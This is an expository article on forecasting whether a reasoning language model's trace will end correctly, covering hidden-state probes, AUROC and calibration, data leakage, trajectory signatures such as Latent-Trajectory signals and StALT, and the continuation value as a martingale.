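# Judging a language model's reasoning before the outcome is known

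## Reasoning traces, outcomes and how predictions are scored

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning can run to thousands of words, and on hard problems in mathematics, logic or programming it often ends in a wrong answer. The answer can be checked once the model finishes, but researchers are increasingly studying whether they can tell earlier, from unfinished reasoning, how it is likely to turn out. They look for evidence in the text itself, in measures of the model's confidence, and in the numbers the model computes internally. Understanding their results requires a few definitions and a clear idea of what makes a forecast good.

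### How a trace comes about

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the problem and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, for models that write code, that at temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token and the output is the same every time. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even, so less likely tokens are drawn more often. Two runs on the same prompt may then differ only in a variable name or use entirely different algorithms.

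*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why writing out its reasoning helps a model. A network has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it performs a fixed number of steps in sequence, however hard the problem. Writing down intermediate steps lets the model record partial results and build on them for as long as the problem requires.

Because of the random draws, the same model often solves a problem on one attempt and fails it on the next. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well models turn informal programming problems into formal specifications, gave OpenAI's gpt5.3-codex three attempts at each of 581 problems. The model solved 75.6% of them at least once but only 34.8% all three times, so it both solved and failed about four problems in ten.

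*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) gives each question its own probability, q, of being solved in a single attempt, and q changes with the temperature. The probability that r attempts include both a success and a failure is then 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r, a formula that appears in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026). A problem with q = 0.9 gives mixed results 27% of the time in three attempts and 65% of the time in ten, so how erratic a model looks depends partly on how many attempts it makes. In that paper's data, two models each attempted 500 software tasks ten times, and results were mixed on 40.6% of the tasks for one model and 34.8% for the other.

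The reasoning a model writes in one attempt is a *trace*. Some models work as agents, which means that they act in steps, running commands or calling tools and reading what comes back; an agent's trace is its sequence of actions in one run. A *prefix* is the problem together with the part of the trace written so far. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, write it as s_t = (x, y_1, …, y_t), where x is the problem and the y's are the steps up to step t. The prefix s_0 is the bare problem. (Steps need a convention. Theirs was to cut the trace at blank lines and merge neighbouring blocks until each had at least 400 tokens.)

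The *outcome label*, Y, is 1 if the finished trace gave a correct answer or solved the task, and 0 otherwise. The label is crude, since a correct answer that rests on an invalid argument still gets a 1. Graders also make mistakes. The one used by Subhnil and colleagues marked some correct answers wrong because the model had written "true" where the answer key had "yes". The label can also depend on the length limit. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, sampled solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with a limit of 224 tokens, and 60.6% counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could parse were correct. A predictor trained on the labels from the 224-token run would largely learn which solutions run long.

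### Hidden states and probes

For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, the *hidden state* at that layer and token. Laguna-XS.2, one of the two models with ten attempts per task, has 40 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, so a trace of 10,000 tokens produces about 800 million numbers. These numbers add no information to the prefix because, as Subhnil and colleagues note, hidden states are a deterministic function of it, so the same model computes the same hidden states from the same prefix. They could still be useful, because a very simple formula may be able to extract from them something that would take effort to work out from the text.

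A *probe* is a small classifier that supplies such a formula. In its plainest version it takes one hidden state h and returns a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this form to predict whether a hidden state, transplanted into a run where the model answers without reasoning, would make that answer right. The same formula works for any yes-or-no property, including eventual success.

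To train a probe, researchers collect finished traces, compute p from their hidden states, and adjust w and b to reduce a penalty: −log p where the label is 1, and −log(1 − p) where it is 0. A forecast of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.11 if the trace succeeds and 2.30 if it fails, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. To train forecasts partway through a trace, Subhnil and colleagues give every step the trace's final label. A mistake at step 3 is therefore labelled 1 if the trace later recovers and succeeds. Over many traces, reducing the penalty moves the probe's output towards the share that succeed from similar states, so the output estimates the *continuation value*, the probability that the model, continuing from a given prefix, ends with a correct answer. Their probe is also larger than the formula above. It is a network of 15 to 17 million parameters that takes in the hidden states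 of all the steps so far.

A successful probe shows that information can be read from a model, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes this caution from work by Alain and Bengio in 2016.

### Ranking successes above failures

The usual measure of a predictor is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve can be ignored, because the area under it has a simpler meaning. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes it as a probability over pairs, each consisting of one success a and one failure b:

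AUROC = Pr(score of a > score of b) + ½ Pr(score of a = score of b).

Take five traces.

| Trace | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 |
| B | correct | 0.7 |
| C | wrong | 0.6 |
| D | correct | 0.4 |
| E | wrong | 0.2 |

Three successes and two failures make six pairs of one success and one failure. A and B both outscore C and E, while D outscores E but not C. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If D had scored 0.6, it would have tied with C. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC would have been 5.5/6, or 0.92. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

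AUROC has an advantage over accuracy when one outcome is rare. In the transplant experiment, only 17% of the hidden states from LLaMA 3.1 8B led to a correct answer. A predictor that always forecast failure would be right 83% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because every pair would be a tie. However, no AUROC threshold shows that a predictor is good enough to use. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) makes this point about medicine, because AUROC leaves out how much harm each kind of mistake does. The meaning of an AUROC also depends on whether the pairs compare attempts at the same problem or at different problems.

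### Calibration

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Treating a score as a probability also requires *calibration*. For example, about 70% of the traces given a 70% forecast should succeed.

Suppose a predictor gives 100 traces a score of 0.95, and 90 of them succeed. It gives another 100 traces a score of 0.85, and 10 of them succeed. The scores rank the traces well: of the 10,000 pairs of a success and a failure, 8,100 are in the right order and 1,800 are ties, for an AUROC of 0.90. But as probabilities, the 0.85 scores are far too high, because only 10% of those traces succeed. An operator who stops every trace with a score below 0.5 would stop none of them. If the predictor gave scores of 0.90 and 0.10 instead, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but the operator would stop 100 traces, 90 of which would have failed.

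Expected calibration error is a common measure of the problem. Computing it means sorting the forecasts into bins, usually ten of equal width, finding the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of traces in each bin. The error is 0.40 for the first set of scores above and zero for the second. The main probe of Subhnil and colleagues had errors of 0.014 and 0.024 on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with AUROCs of about 0.81.

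A score can rank traces well and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a score that is always slightly above 0.5 for one class and slightly below it for the other, which ranks perfectly but is very badly calibrated. Conversely, if half of all traces succeed, a forecast of 0.5 for every trace is perfectly calibrated but can't tell them apart. Most work on reasoning models reports AUROC, which measures only ranking. This is sometimes reasonable. One of the signals in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) is the confidence that a model states in words, which is often on the wrong scale even when its ranking is informative. Ignoring calibration is a more serious problem for unfinished runs. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu (2026) argues that AUROC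 does not test whether the stated chance of success is right at each point along the run.

### What a predictor may know

These scores are meaningless if the predictor had access to information it would lack in actual use, a problem machine-learning researchers call leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) documents it in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. Two of the kinds of leakage it describes matter a great deal for reasoning traces.

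One error arises when training and test data are not independent. Their example is a medical study with images of the same patient in both sets, so the system is tested on patients it has already seen even though the study makes claims about new ones. Multiple attempts at the same problem create the same dependence. If a model nearly always fails a problem, a probe trained on two of its attempts can score well on two others by associating the problem's vocabulary with failure. Researchers can prevent this by keeping all attempts at a problem in the same set. They typically divide the problems into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test set.

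The size of the effect varies. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a probe for wrong answers to questions about scientists, with several questions per person. Its AUROC was 0.730 when all questions about a person stayed on one side of the split, and 0.904 when they could fall on both. Subhnil and colleagues found that splitting by trace changed AUROC by at most 0.01, although 97.6% of the test traces then shared a problem with the training set. Perhaps 35,854 problems with about four traces each were too many to memorise. But on the smaller model, the difference in how often the probe missed two kinds of failed trace went from 0.037 to 0.085, so a steady AUROC does not prove that the split was harmless. Kirin admits that such leakage inflated the results of an earlier paper.

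The other kind concerns time, and the rule is that **a score at token t may depend only on what exists at token t.** A score for an unfinished trace that follows this rule is an *in-process evaluation*. An *outcome-based signature* is a feature that researchers identify by comparing finished traces that succeeded with finished traces that failed, and it may or may not be computable before a trace ends. The rule restricts the score's inputs, so training may still use the outcomes of other, finished traces. The score may also use a problem's past success rate, since that exists before the first token.

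*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), on predicting students' results from course software logs, adds that the cut at time t has to come before any other processing. If we rescale a trace's numbers by their average over the whole trace and then discard everything after t, the remaining numbers still depend on the discarded ones.

A prediction made partway through a run can use information that isn't available yet, and this can be hard to spot. Using the run's final length is an obvious case. Predicting "a tenth of the way through" is less obvious, but nobody can locate that point until the run has ended. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore place their checkpoints after a fixed number of an agent's turns. The set of runs still changes from one checkpoint to the next, because short runs drop out. One of their data sets had 79,929 runs at turn 2 and 35,554 at turn 20, so they also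 followed a fixed group of runs that all lasted at least ten turns. Kirin found a subtler problem in earlier work on the grade-school problems. To keep the answer out of the probe's input, the procedure cut each solution where the correct number first appeared. The position of the cut then depended on whether the solution contained the correct number, which is nearly the same as what the probe was supposed to predict.

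The same probe can sometimes be used both during a trace and after it ends. The probe in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) turns each token's hidden state into a set of features and keeps the largest value of each feature so far. This calculation follows the rule if it stops at token t, because it then uses no later tokens, but running it over the whole trace evaluates reasoning that is already finished.

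### Who wants such a score

The most obvious reason to predict failure early is to save time and computation. A failing agent may use a great deal of both before anyone knows that it has failed, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite failure rates of 41% to 86.7% across seven agent frameworks. With a reliable warning, an operator could stop the run, change the agent's strategy or call in a human, which matters as much for oversight as for saving resources. Other researchers want to choose among attempts or decide when to withhold an answer. When Kirin used a probe on finished answers to discard the least promising 30%, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.2 percentage points. Some researchers mainly want to understand the model, and Nwadike and colleagues argue that final-answer accuracy does little to help diagnose the process behind an individual solution.

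These users need different things from a score. A user picking the best of eight attempts at one problem can rely on a correct ranking of them, and calibration hardly matters. A user deciding whether to pay for another 10,000 tokens needs a probability they can trust before most of the tokens have been generated.

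## Outcome-based signatures and why they come after the fact

Most of the known differences between successful and failed traces are outcome-based signatures, which researchers found by comparing finished traces. Some of these signatures separate the two groups well, but they often can't be measured halfway through a trace to judge how it is going. Where they can be, they tend to work less well.

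### Four ways to depend on the ending

The mildest dependence on outcomes is that researchers used the final answers to sort the traces. Every outcome-based signature and every probe trained on outcome labels has this dependence, which is harmless as long as the outcomes come from finished traces other than the one being judged.

A signature's formula may include the last hidden state or the total length. For example, nobody can calculate how far the hidden state moved between the first and last tokens until the model has generated the last one. An operator can use the current token instead, but that is a different measurement and has to be validated separately.

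Researchers may express positions in the trace as fractions of its total length, which is unknown until the trace ends. Fractions let them average traces of different lengths by rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1. Counting tokens or steps doesn't require knowing the total length, but a fixed count falls at different stages of the reasoning in long and short traces.

Finally, the measurement may require the correct answer. For example, finding when a model started to favour the right answer requires an answer key. Benchmarks come with one, but in ordinary use there is none, so an operator can only substitute a guess about which answer is correct.

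### Why such a signature can't judge a running trace

The argument has three premises.

1. By the rule about time, a score at token t may use only what exists at token t.
2. The signature depends on something later, such as the final hidden state.
3. Two traces can share their first t tokens and then differ in that later thing. Since the model draws each token at random, this happens all the time.

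Two traces can therefore share a prefix but have different signature values, so no calculation on the prefix alone can give the right value for both.

This conclusion doesn't rule out that the prefix could contain a good predictor of success, perhaps even a close relative of the signature. But an AUROC measured with the full formula on finished traces doesn't show how well a shortened formula works on unfinished ones, so researchers have to measure it again at each point where they want to use the shortened formula. The argument's second premise is also false for some signatures. A running total or running average can be computed at every token, so researchers only need to test whether it separates successes from failures early enough to be useful.

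### Latent-Trajectory signals

A set of three measurements called Latent-Trajectory signals shows both cases. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, cut each trace into blocks of 500 tokens and average the hidden states within each block. At any one layer, a trace of N blocks then becomes a path through N points, h_1 to h_N. Writing ‖x‖ for the length of a vector x, the signals are:

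- Net Change = ‖h_N − h_1‖ / N
- Cumulative Change = ‖h_2 − h_1‖ + ‖h_3 − h_2‖ + … + ‖h_N − h_(N−1)‖
- Aligned Change = the average cosine of the angle between each move, h_n − h_(n−1), and the overall displacement, h_N − h_1

The cosine is 1 for a move in the same direction as the overall displacement, 0 for a move at right angles to it and −1 for a move in the opposite direction. Each signal is an average over all layers.

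Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose there is one layer, and the path runs through (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 3) and (0, 3). Its moves have lengths 4, 3 and 4, and it ends 3 units from where it started. The table gives the signals after two, three and four points, and for a second path that shares the first three points but ends at (8, 6).

| Path so far | Net Change | Cumulative Change | Aligned Change |
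|---|---|---|---|
| First two points | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| First three points | 1.67 | 7 | 0.70 |
| All four, ending at (0, 3) | 0.75 | 11 | 0.33 |
| All four, ending at (8, 6) | 2.50 | 12 | 0.80 |

Each new point only adds a term to Cumulative Change, but in Aligned Change it also changes the overall displacement and therefore the score of every earlier move. The opening move from (0, 0) to (4, 0) has a cosine of 1 after two points, 0.8 after three, and 0 if the path ends at (0, 3). If the path ends at (8, 6) instead, the cosine stays at 0.8. Halfway through, after two points, Aligned Change is 1 for any path because the only move so far is the overall displacement.

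Vilas and colleagues computed the signals for three open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-14B. The models made five attempts at each of 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME 2025) and 180 problems about finding the shortest route through 6 to 13 points. Correct traces tended to have higher Net and Aligned Change and lower Cumulative Change, meaning they ended further from where they began and wandered less on the way. Averaged over the nine model-dataset pairs, the AUROCs were 0.71 for Net Change, 0.74 for Cumulative Change (with its sign reversed) and 0.73 for Aligned Change. The best measure of the model's confidence in its final answer reached 0.59.

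These are pooled AUROCs, so some of the separation may come from differences between problems. They also vary a lot. For Qwen3, Cumulative Change scored 0.66 on the science questions and 0.95 on the 30 mathematics problems. A few of the detailed figures look like copying errors, because Net and Aligned Change have the same AUROC to three decimals for Phi-4 on two of the datasets.

To test the signals on unfinished traces, Vilas and colleagues recomputed them every 500 tokens, treating the latest block as the final one. They left out Aligned Change, which they considered inconsistent when applied early. The other two rose above 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens, which is better than guessing but well below the full-trace results. And 4,000 tokens isn't always early, since responses in the dataset with the shortest ones averaged about 5,000 tokens.

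They also used a classifier trained on the early signals to pick one of five parallel attempts to continue after 2,000 tokens, and stopped the other four. Compared with finishing all five and taking a majority vote, this saved 49% to 72% of the tokens, while accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +6.7 percentage points. The largest gain is two mathematics problems out of 30. Still, the result is encouraging, because all five attempts are at the same problem, so the classifier can't do well merely by spotting hard problems. The comparison leaves out the accuracy of picking an attempt at random, which would have saved at least as many tokens. With a different set of signals from the first 512 tokens, Bulut found no detectable gain over a question-only baseline.

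### How much of a signature is just length

Failed traces are often longer than successful ones, and two of the Latent-Trajectory formulas depend directly on total length. Cumulative Change has one term for each move, so it grows with the trace, and Net Change has the number of blocks in its denominator. Both would therefore partly separate the two groups even if their individual blocks looked the same. At a fixed checkpoint, every trace still running has the same number of blocks, so length no longer helps separate them. That may explain part of the drop in AUROC on unfinished traces.

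Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, show how misleading length can be. They study directness, the distance between a path's start and end divided by the path's length. The toy path ending at (0, 3) has a directness of 3/11, or 0.27. A random path of n steps typically ends about √n steps from its start, so its directness is roughly 1/√n. This is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000, although the individual steps are no different.

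For six reasoning models working on competitive programming problems, the median correlation between a problem's difficulty and the directness of the trace was −0.73. Harder problems seemed to produce more meandering paths, but they also produce longer traces. When Gjølbye and colleagues subtracted the part of directness that trace length predicts, the median correlation became +0.41. (In mathematics it was only +0.05.) These correlations concern difficulty, not success, but any signature that compares the distance between a path's ends with the path's length is open to the same error. The correction makes comparisons between finished traces fairer, but it requires the total length, so it can't be applied before a trace is finished.

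Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, propose a signature that avoids both the last state and the total length. Their measure, StALT, starts from how much the hidden state at each layer changes from one token to the next. It then averages these changes over the layers, giving more weight to layers that do more to the current token. If h(t, l) is the hidden state for token t at layer l, the weight is

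w(t, l) = e^‖h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)‖ / Σ_k e^‖h(t, k) − h(t, k−1)‖,

and StALT is the average over all tokens of Σ_l w(t, l) · ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖. A program could update this average after every token, so the formula complies with the rule about time.

The evidence for it, however, comes from finished traces. Furuya and Tanimura discovered the pattern by rescaling traces to a common length and comparing right and wrong ones position by position. In the reasoning model they examined, Qwen3-0.6B, the difference was greatest near the end of generation. They then computed StALT over whole traces, with these AUROCs on two mathematics benchmarks:

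| Model | MATH-500: StALT | MATH-500: token count | GSM8K: StALT | GSM8K: token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Counting tokens and treating shorter traces as more likely to be right did at least as well as StALT in eight of the ten comparisons. StALT still separated right from wrong among traces of similar length from Qwen3-4B, so it isn't only a stand-in for length. But nobody has shown that it does so early in a trace. If the difference arises near the end, an average over the first thousand tokens would mostly miss it.

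### A quarter of the way through

A difference visible at 25% of a trace may not be visible to someone watching it unfold, because the 25% point depends on the trace's final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured how much information such a checkpoint can leak. They rebuilt Automata, a published failure predictor that condenses an agent's run into moves between a small number of states, and tested it on a coding agent. Its AUROC was 0.630 at 25% of each run, 0.566 at a fixed turn chosen to give the predictor a similar number of turns, and 0.571 at a fixed number of tokens.

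A checkpoint set at a fixed percentage of a run reveals the run's final length. If the first quarter contains 20 turns, the whole run has about 80, and a classifier can learn to exploit this. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614. This is why about half of Automata's above-chance performance at the 25% mark disappeared when the checkpoint's position no longer revealed the length.

### Where right and wrong traces part

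Numbering the steps avoids this leak. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solve grade-school math problems from GSM8K in steps marked "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. They recorded the final layer's hidden state just before each step marker and just before the marker that introduces the answer.

Correct and incorrect traces were similar early on and differed more near the answer. Between the first two markers, the hidden state moved an average distance of 170.1 in correct traces and 169.8 in incorrect ones. Between the last step and the answer marker, the averages were 115.0 and 101.6. Classifiers also did better with late features. Their average AUROC across layers was 0.63 with features from the first two steps and 0.83 with features from the last step and the answer marker, with a peak of 0.87. The number of steps alone,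 which isn't available until the end, gave 0.65, about the same as the early features.

Sun and colleagues call the late result mid-reasoning prediction. The classifier runs before the answer appears, but by then the reasoning is complete and only the answer remains to be generated. The model can still be made to check its work, and Sun and colleagues tried this on the 12% of problems that the classifier flagged. In their most successful version, an added reasoning step corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions in this group but made 14 right ones wrong, raising accuracy by a net 0.91 percentage points. Adding the step to every problem lowered accuracy by 1.59 points.

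The late signature also depends heavily on the setting. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on harder mathematics problems and to 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the model could choose its own format.

Another of their experiments does work while the model is still generating a trace. They averaged the hidden states of correct traces at each numbered step to get a reference path, then steered the model back whenever its hidden states moved too far from that path. The steering requires only the current step number and the steps so far. On problems with six steps, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0%, but on those with five or fewer it hardly changed.

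In some models, correct and incorrect paths barely separate. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (Wang, Vu and colleagues, 2025) studied COCONUT, a method in which the model feeds each hidden state back in as its next input instead of writing its intermediate reasoning in words. The version studied used GPT-2, a small, old model, and produced six of these "thoughts" for each GSM8K problem. Average straightness (the same ratio as directness) was 0.22 for correct paths and 0.21 for incorrect ones. The typical distance of the thoughts from their centre was 19.8 in correct paths and 19.4 in incorrect ones, a statistically significant but small difference. Models trained to pick the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy only from 31.1% to 33.4%, while a perfect choice would have reached 42.6%.

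Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training, which rewards correct answers but doesn't impose any structure on the thoughts. The fixed path length may also matter. Every path had exactly six points, so the path statistics couldn't draw on differences in length, which help them elsewhere. Either way, a new kind of model may not show geometric differences between right and wrong reasoning.

### Answer-distribution trajectories

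All of these signatures describe the shape of a path, but not which answer the path leads to. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks how likely each answer is as the model reasons. Let p_k(a) be the probability that the model ends with answer a if it continues from its first k tokens of reasoning. The sequence p_0, p_1, p_2, ... is the answer-distribution trajectory, and p_k(a) for the correct answer a is the continuation value.

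The probabilities a model assigns to each answer contain more information than a measure of uncertainty such as entropy. If the model moves from 80% on "12" and 20% on "18" to the reverse, its preferred answer changes but its entropy does not.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call an answer dominant if no other answer is more probable at that point. They use the dominance of the correct answer to distinguish four ways to succeed and four ways to fail:

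| Mechanism | Final answer | Correct answer dominant at the start? | In between? | At the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable success | right | yes | always | yes |
| Detour success | right | yes | not always | yes |
| Rescue | right | no | either | yes |
| Fragile success | right | either | either | no |
| Never discovered | wrong | no | never | no |
| Escape | wrong | yes | either | no |
| Failed rescue | wrong | no | at some point | no |
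| Stochastic miss | wrong | either | either | yes |

Fragile successes and stochastic misses occur because the recorded answer is a single random draw. A model with a 60% chance of answering correctly at the end of its reasoning will sometimes answer incorrectly.

No prefix of a trace determines which mechanism applies. If the correct answer wasn't dominant at the start but is now, the trace looks like a rescue, and it will be one if the answer stays dominant and the model gives it. If the answer loses its lead, the trace may become a failed rescue or a fragile success. If the answer keeps its lead but the final draw is wrong, the trace is a stochastic miss. Similarly, a trace looks like an escape when the correct answer led at first and has now fallen behind, but the answer may recover, which would make the trace a detour. Enumerating the possible histories shows that at least four of the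 eight labels remain possible at any point before the end. Assigning the labels also requires the answer key, so a trace on a new problem can't be labeled even after it has finished.

Commitment time can be computed without the answer key, but only once the trace is complete. It is the first position k from which some answer's probability stays at or above 0.8 through the end of the trace, divided by the total length K. The later probabilities and K are both unknown while the model is still reasoning. An operator could instead check whether one answer has stayed above 0.8 for the last ten checkpoints. This check can be run during the trace, but the favored answer may still change afterward.

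The distributions themselves depend only on the prefix, so in principle an operator could follow them as the trace grows and see which answer leads and how often the lead changes. The obstacle is the amount of compute this takes. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimated each distribution from 16 rollouts, at a checkpoint every 16 tokens. A trace of 600 tokens, the longest they allowed, would need more than 600 rollouts.

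### What finished traces are good for

None of this matters to someone who only has to judge finished work. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several attempts at a problem and take a majority vote, and a signature can reduce the tokens this takes. Vilas and colleagues generated attempts one at a time and accepted the first whose signal passed a threshold. If none of five passed, they took a majority vote. On average this used 48% fewer tokens than always voting among five, and accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by up to 14.1 points for Qwen3 on the 30 mathematics problems, but the change on the science questions was between −1.4 and +2.2 points. They judged each attempt after it was complete, so they could use signals that depend on the last hidden state.

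Developers who train models on reasoning traces also work with finished traces, and a signature could help them choose which to keep when they have no answer key. Furuya and Tanimura suggest using StALT as a training reward that requires no labels. They haven't tested this, and rewarding high StALT could discourage a change that improves the answers. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions and tested it on the same problems, accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily.

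Signatures are perhaps most useful for describing how models differ. Gjølbye and colleagues compared their six reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. On programming problems, the length-corrected correlation between difficulty and directness was +0.41 for the reasoning models and −0.04 for the others, which suggests that training for reasoning changes more than the length of a model's reasoning. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions settle on an answer earlier than their counterparts without that training, and that a higher temperature delays the decision. But on every measure they used, traces from the same model on the same benchmark differed more than the averages for different models did, so a model's profile is a poor guide to any one of its attempts.

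## The chance of success from a partial trace

A forecast made partway through a trace needs something definite to forecast. The natural choice is the continuation value, the chance of success from the current prefix:

V_t = Pr(Y = 1 | s_t),

where s_t is the prefix after t tokens and Y is the outcome label. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call this the potential of a partial trace, and Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, call it the success probability. In reinforcement learning, where the idea is much older, it is the value function.

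V_t satisfies the rule about time because it depends only on the prefix and on how the model continues. It is also the best possible forecast from the prefix. If the model succeeds from some prefix 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has the lowest expected penalty and is calibrated by definition. An operator deciding whether to pay for more tokens would want this number.

A high value doesn't mean that the reasoning so far is sound, because a prefix can contain an arithmetic error that the model usually corrects later. The value can also be low when the reasoning has no errors but the hard part is still to come. V_t also depends on the model, temperature and token limit, so the same text can have a different value if any of these changes.

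### No expected drift

Suppose V_t is 0.5 and the next token will be either "so" or "but". The model writes "so" with probability 0.8 and would then succeed 60% of the time. It writes "but" with probability 0.2 and would then succeed 10% of the time. The expected value after the next token is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as before.

The numbers have to work out this way. The chance of success now is the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by the probability that the model writes that token:

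V_t = Σ_a π(a | s_t) · V_{t+1}(a) = E[V_{t+1} | s_t],

where π(a | s_t) is the probability of token a and V_{t+1}(a) is the value once the model has written it. Applying the same step again and again shows that the expected value at every later point is also V_t. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, builds a theory of which tokens matter on this fact.

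If a trace has a value of 0.3, there is no reason to expect that value to rise again. The model may well correct its mistake later, but the 0.3 already includes that possibility.

The result holds only if the model continues by its own sampling. If a program always takes the most probable token instead, the value can drift in either direction. The value tends to rise if someone selects among continuations, as Bachmann and colleagues did by sampling several candidate chunks of reasoning, estimating the value after each and keeping the best. The average must also include finished traces. If the easy successes finish early, the average value of the traces still running can fall even though the expected change in each trace's value is zero.

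This gives an easy way to test any forecaster. If its average forecast for a fixed group of traces rises from 0.5 to 0.6 along the way, the forecasts are wrong somewhere, even if they rank the traces well. The continuation value always passes this test, however bad the reasoning is. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies a similar test to the beliefs a model states in words, by measuring how well an earlier belief predicts the direction in which the belief will change. Stated beliefs can fail, for example if a model tends to become more confident in the answer it already favours, whatever it finds.

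### What sorting by outcome does

Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average value of traces that end correctly never falls from one token to the next. This is consistent with the absence of drift, because the rise comes from sorting the traces by outcome. Traces with high values succeed more often, so they make up a larger share of the successes than of the failures.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Take many attempts by one model at one problem, and let p = V_0 be the chance of success at the start. Of the attempts with value v at time t, a share v will succeed. The average value among eventual successes is therefore

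E[V_t | Y = 1] = E[V_t²] / p = p + Var(V_t) / p,

because E[V_t²] = Var(V_t) + p². Among failures it is

E[V_t | Y = 0] = E[V_t(1 − V_t)] / (1 − p) = p − Var(V_t) / (1 − p).

Subtracting one from the other leaves

gap = Var(V_t) / (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is the variance of the outcome label, so the gap is the share of that variance that the prefix accounts for. It starts at 0, when every attempt has the value p, and never decreases, reaching 1 once every attempt has an answer and the values are all 0 or 1. Medical statisticians use the same kind of gap to judge predictions of disease. The "discrimination slope" in *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* is the difference in average predicted risk between people who have the disease and people who don't.

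In Li's theory, each token adds to the gap in proportion to the variance of V_{t+1} over the tokens the model might have written at that point. This variance is zero where every likely token leads to the same chance of success, and large at a fork, where likely tokens lead to very different chances.

(All of this concerns attempts at one problem. When a data set mixes problems, V_0 differs between them, so successes and failures already have different average values before the model has written anything.)

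Individual traces are also more uneven than the averages suggest. Bachmann and colleagues estimated the values along correct traces from six models on the competition problems of AIME 2024. Depending on the model, only 15% to 45% of the curves rose steadily. Many had sharp jumps, and between 5% and 41% had sharp drops, often where the model tried an approach that didn't work. Some stayed near zero until the end, usually because the model had guessed. The paper's theorem is only about the average of many traces, so these erratic curves don't contradict it, although Bachmann and colleagues describe them as doing so.

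### A perfect forecaster with an AUROC of 0.70

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and that at time t half of its attempts have a value of 0.7 and the other half have 0.3. Out of 1,000 attempts, 350 of the 500 in the stronger group will succeed, as will 150 of the 500 in the weaker group. The average value of the 500 successes is (350 × 0.7 + 150 × 0.3) / 500 = 0.58, and the average for the failures is 0.42. The formula gives the same gap, since the variance of the values is 0.04, the variance of the outcomes is 0.25, and 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16. The value at time t therefore accounts for 16% of the variance in outcomes.

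Suppose a forecaster knows every value exactly. Its AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly drawn success above a randomly drawn failure, with ties counted as half. The success comes from the stronger group with probability 0.7, and the failure comes from the weaker group with the same probability, so the forecaster ranks them correctly 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. They come from the same group, and tie, 42% of the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70.

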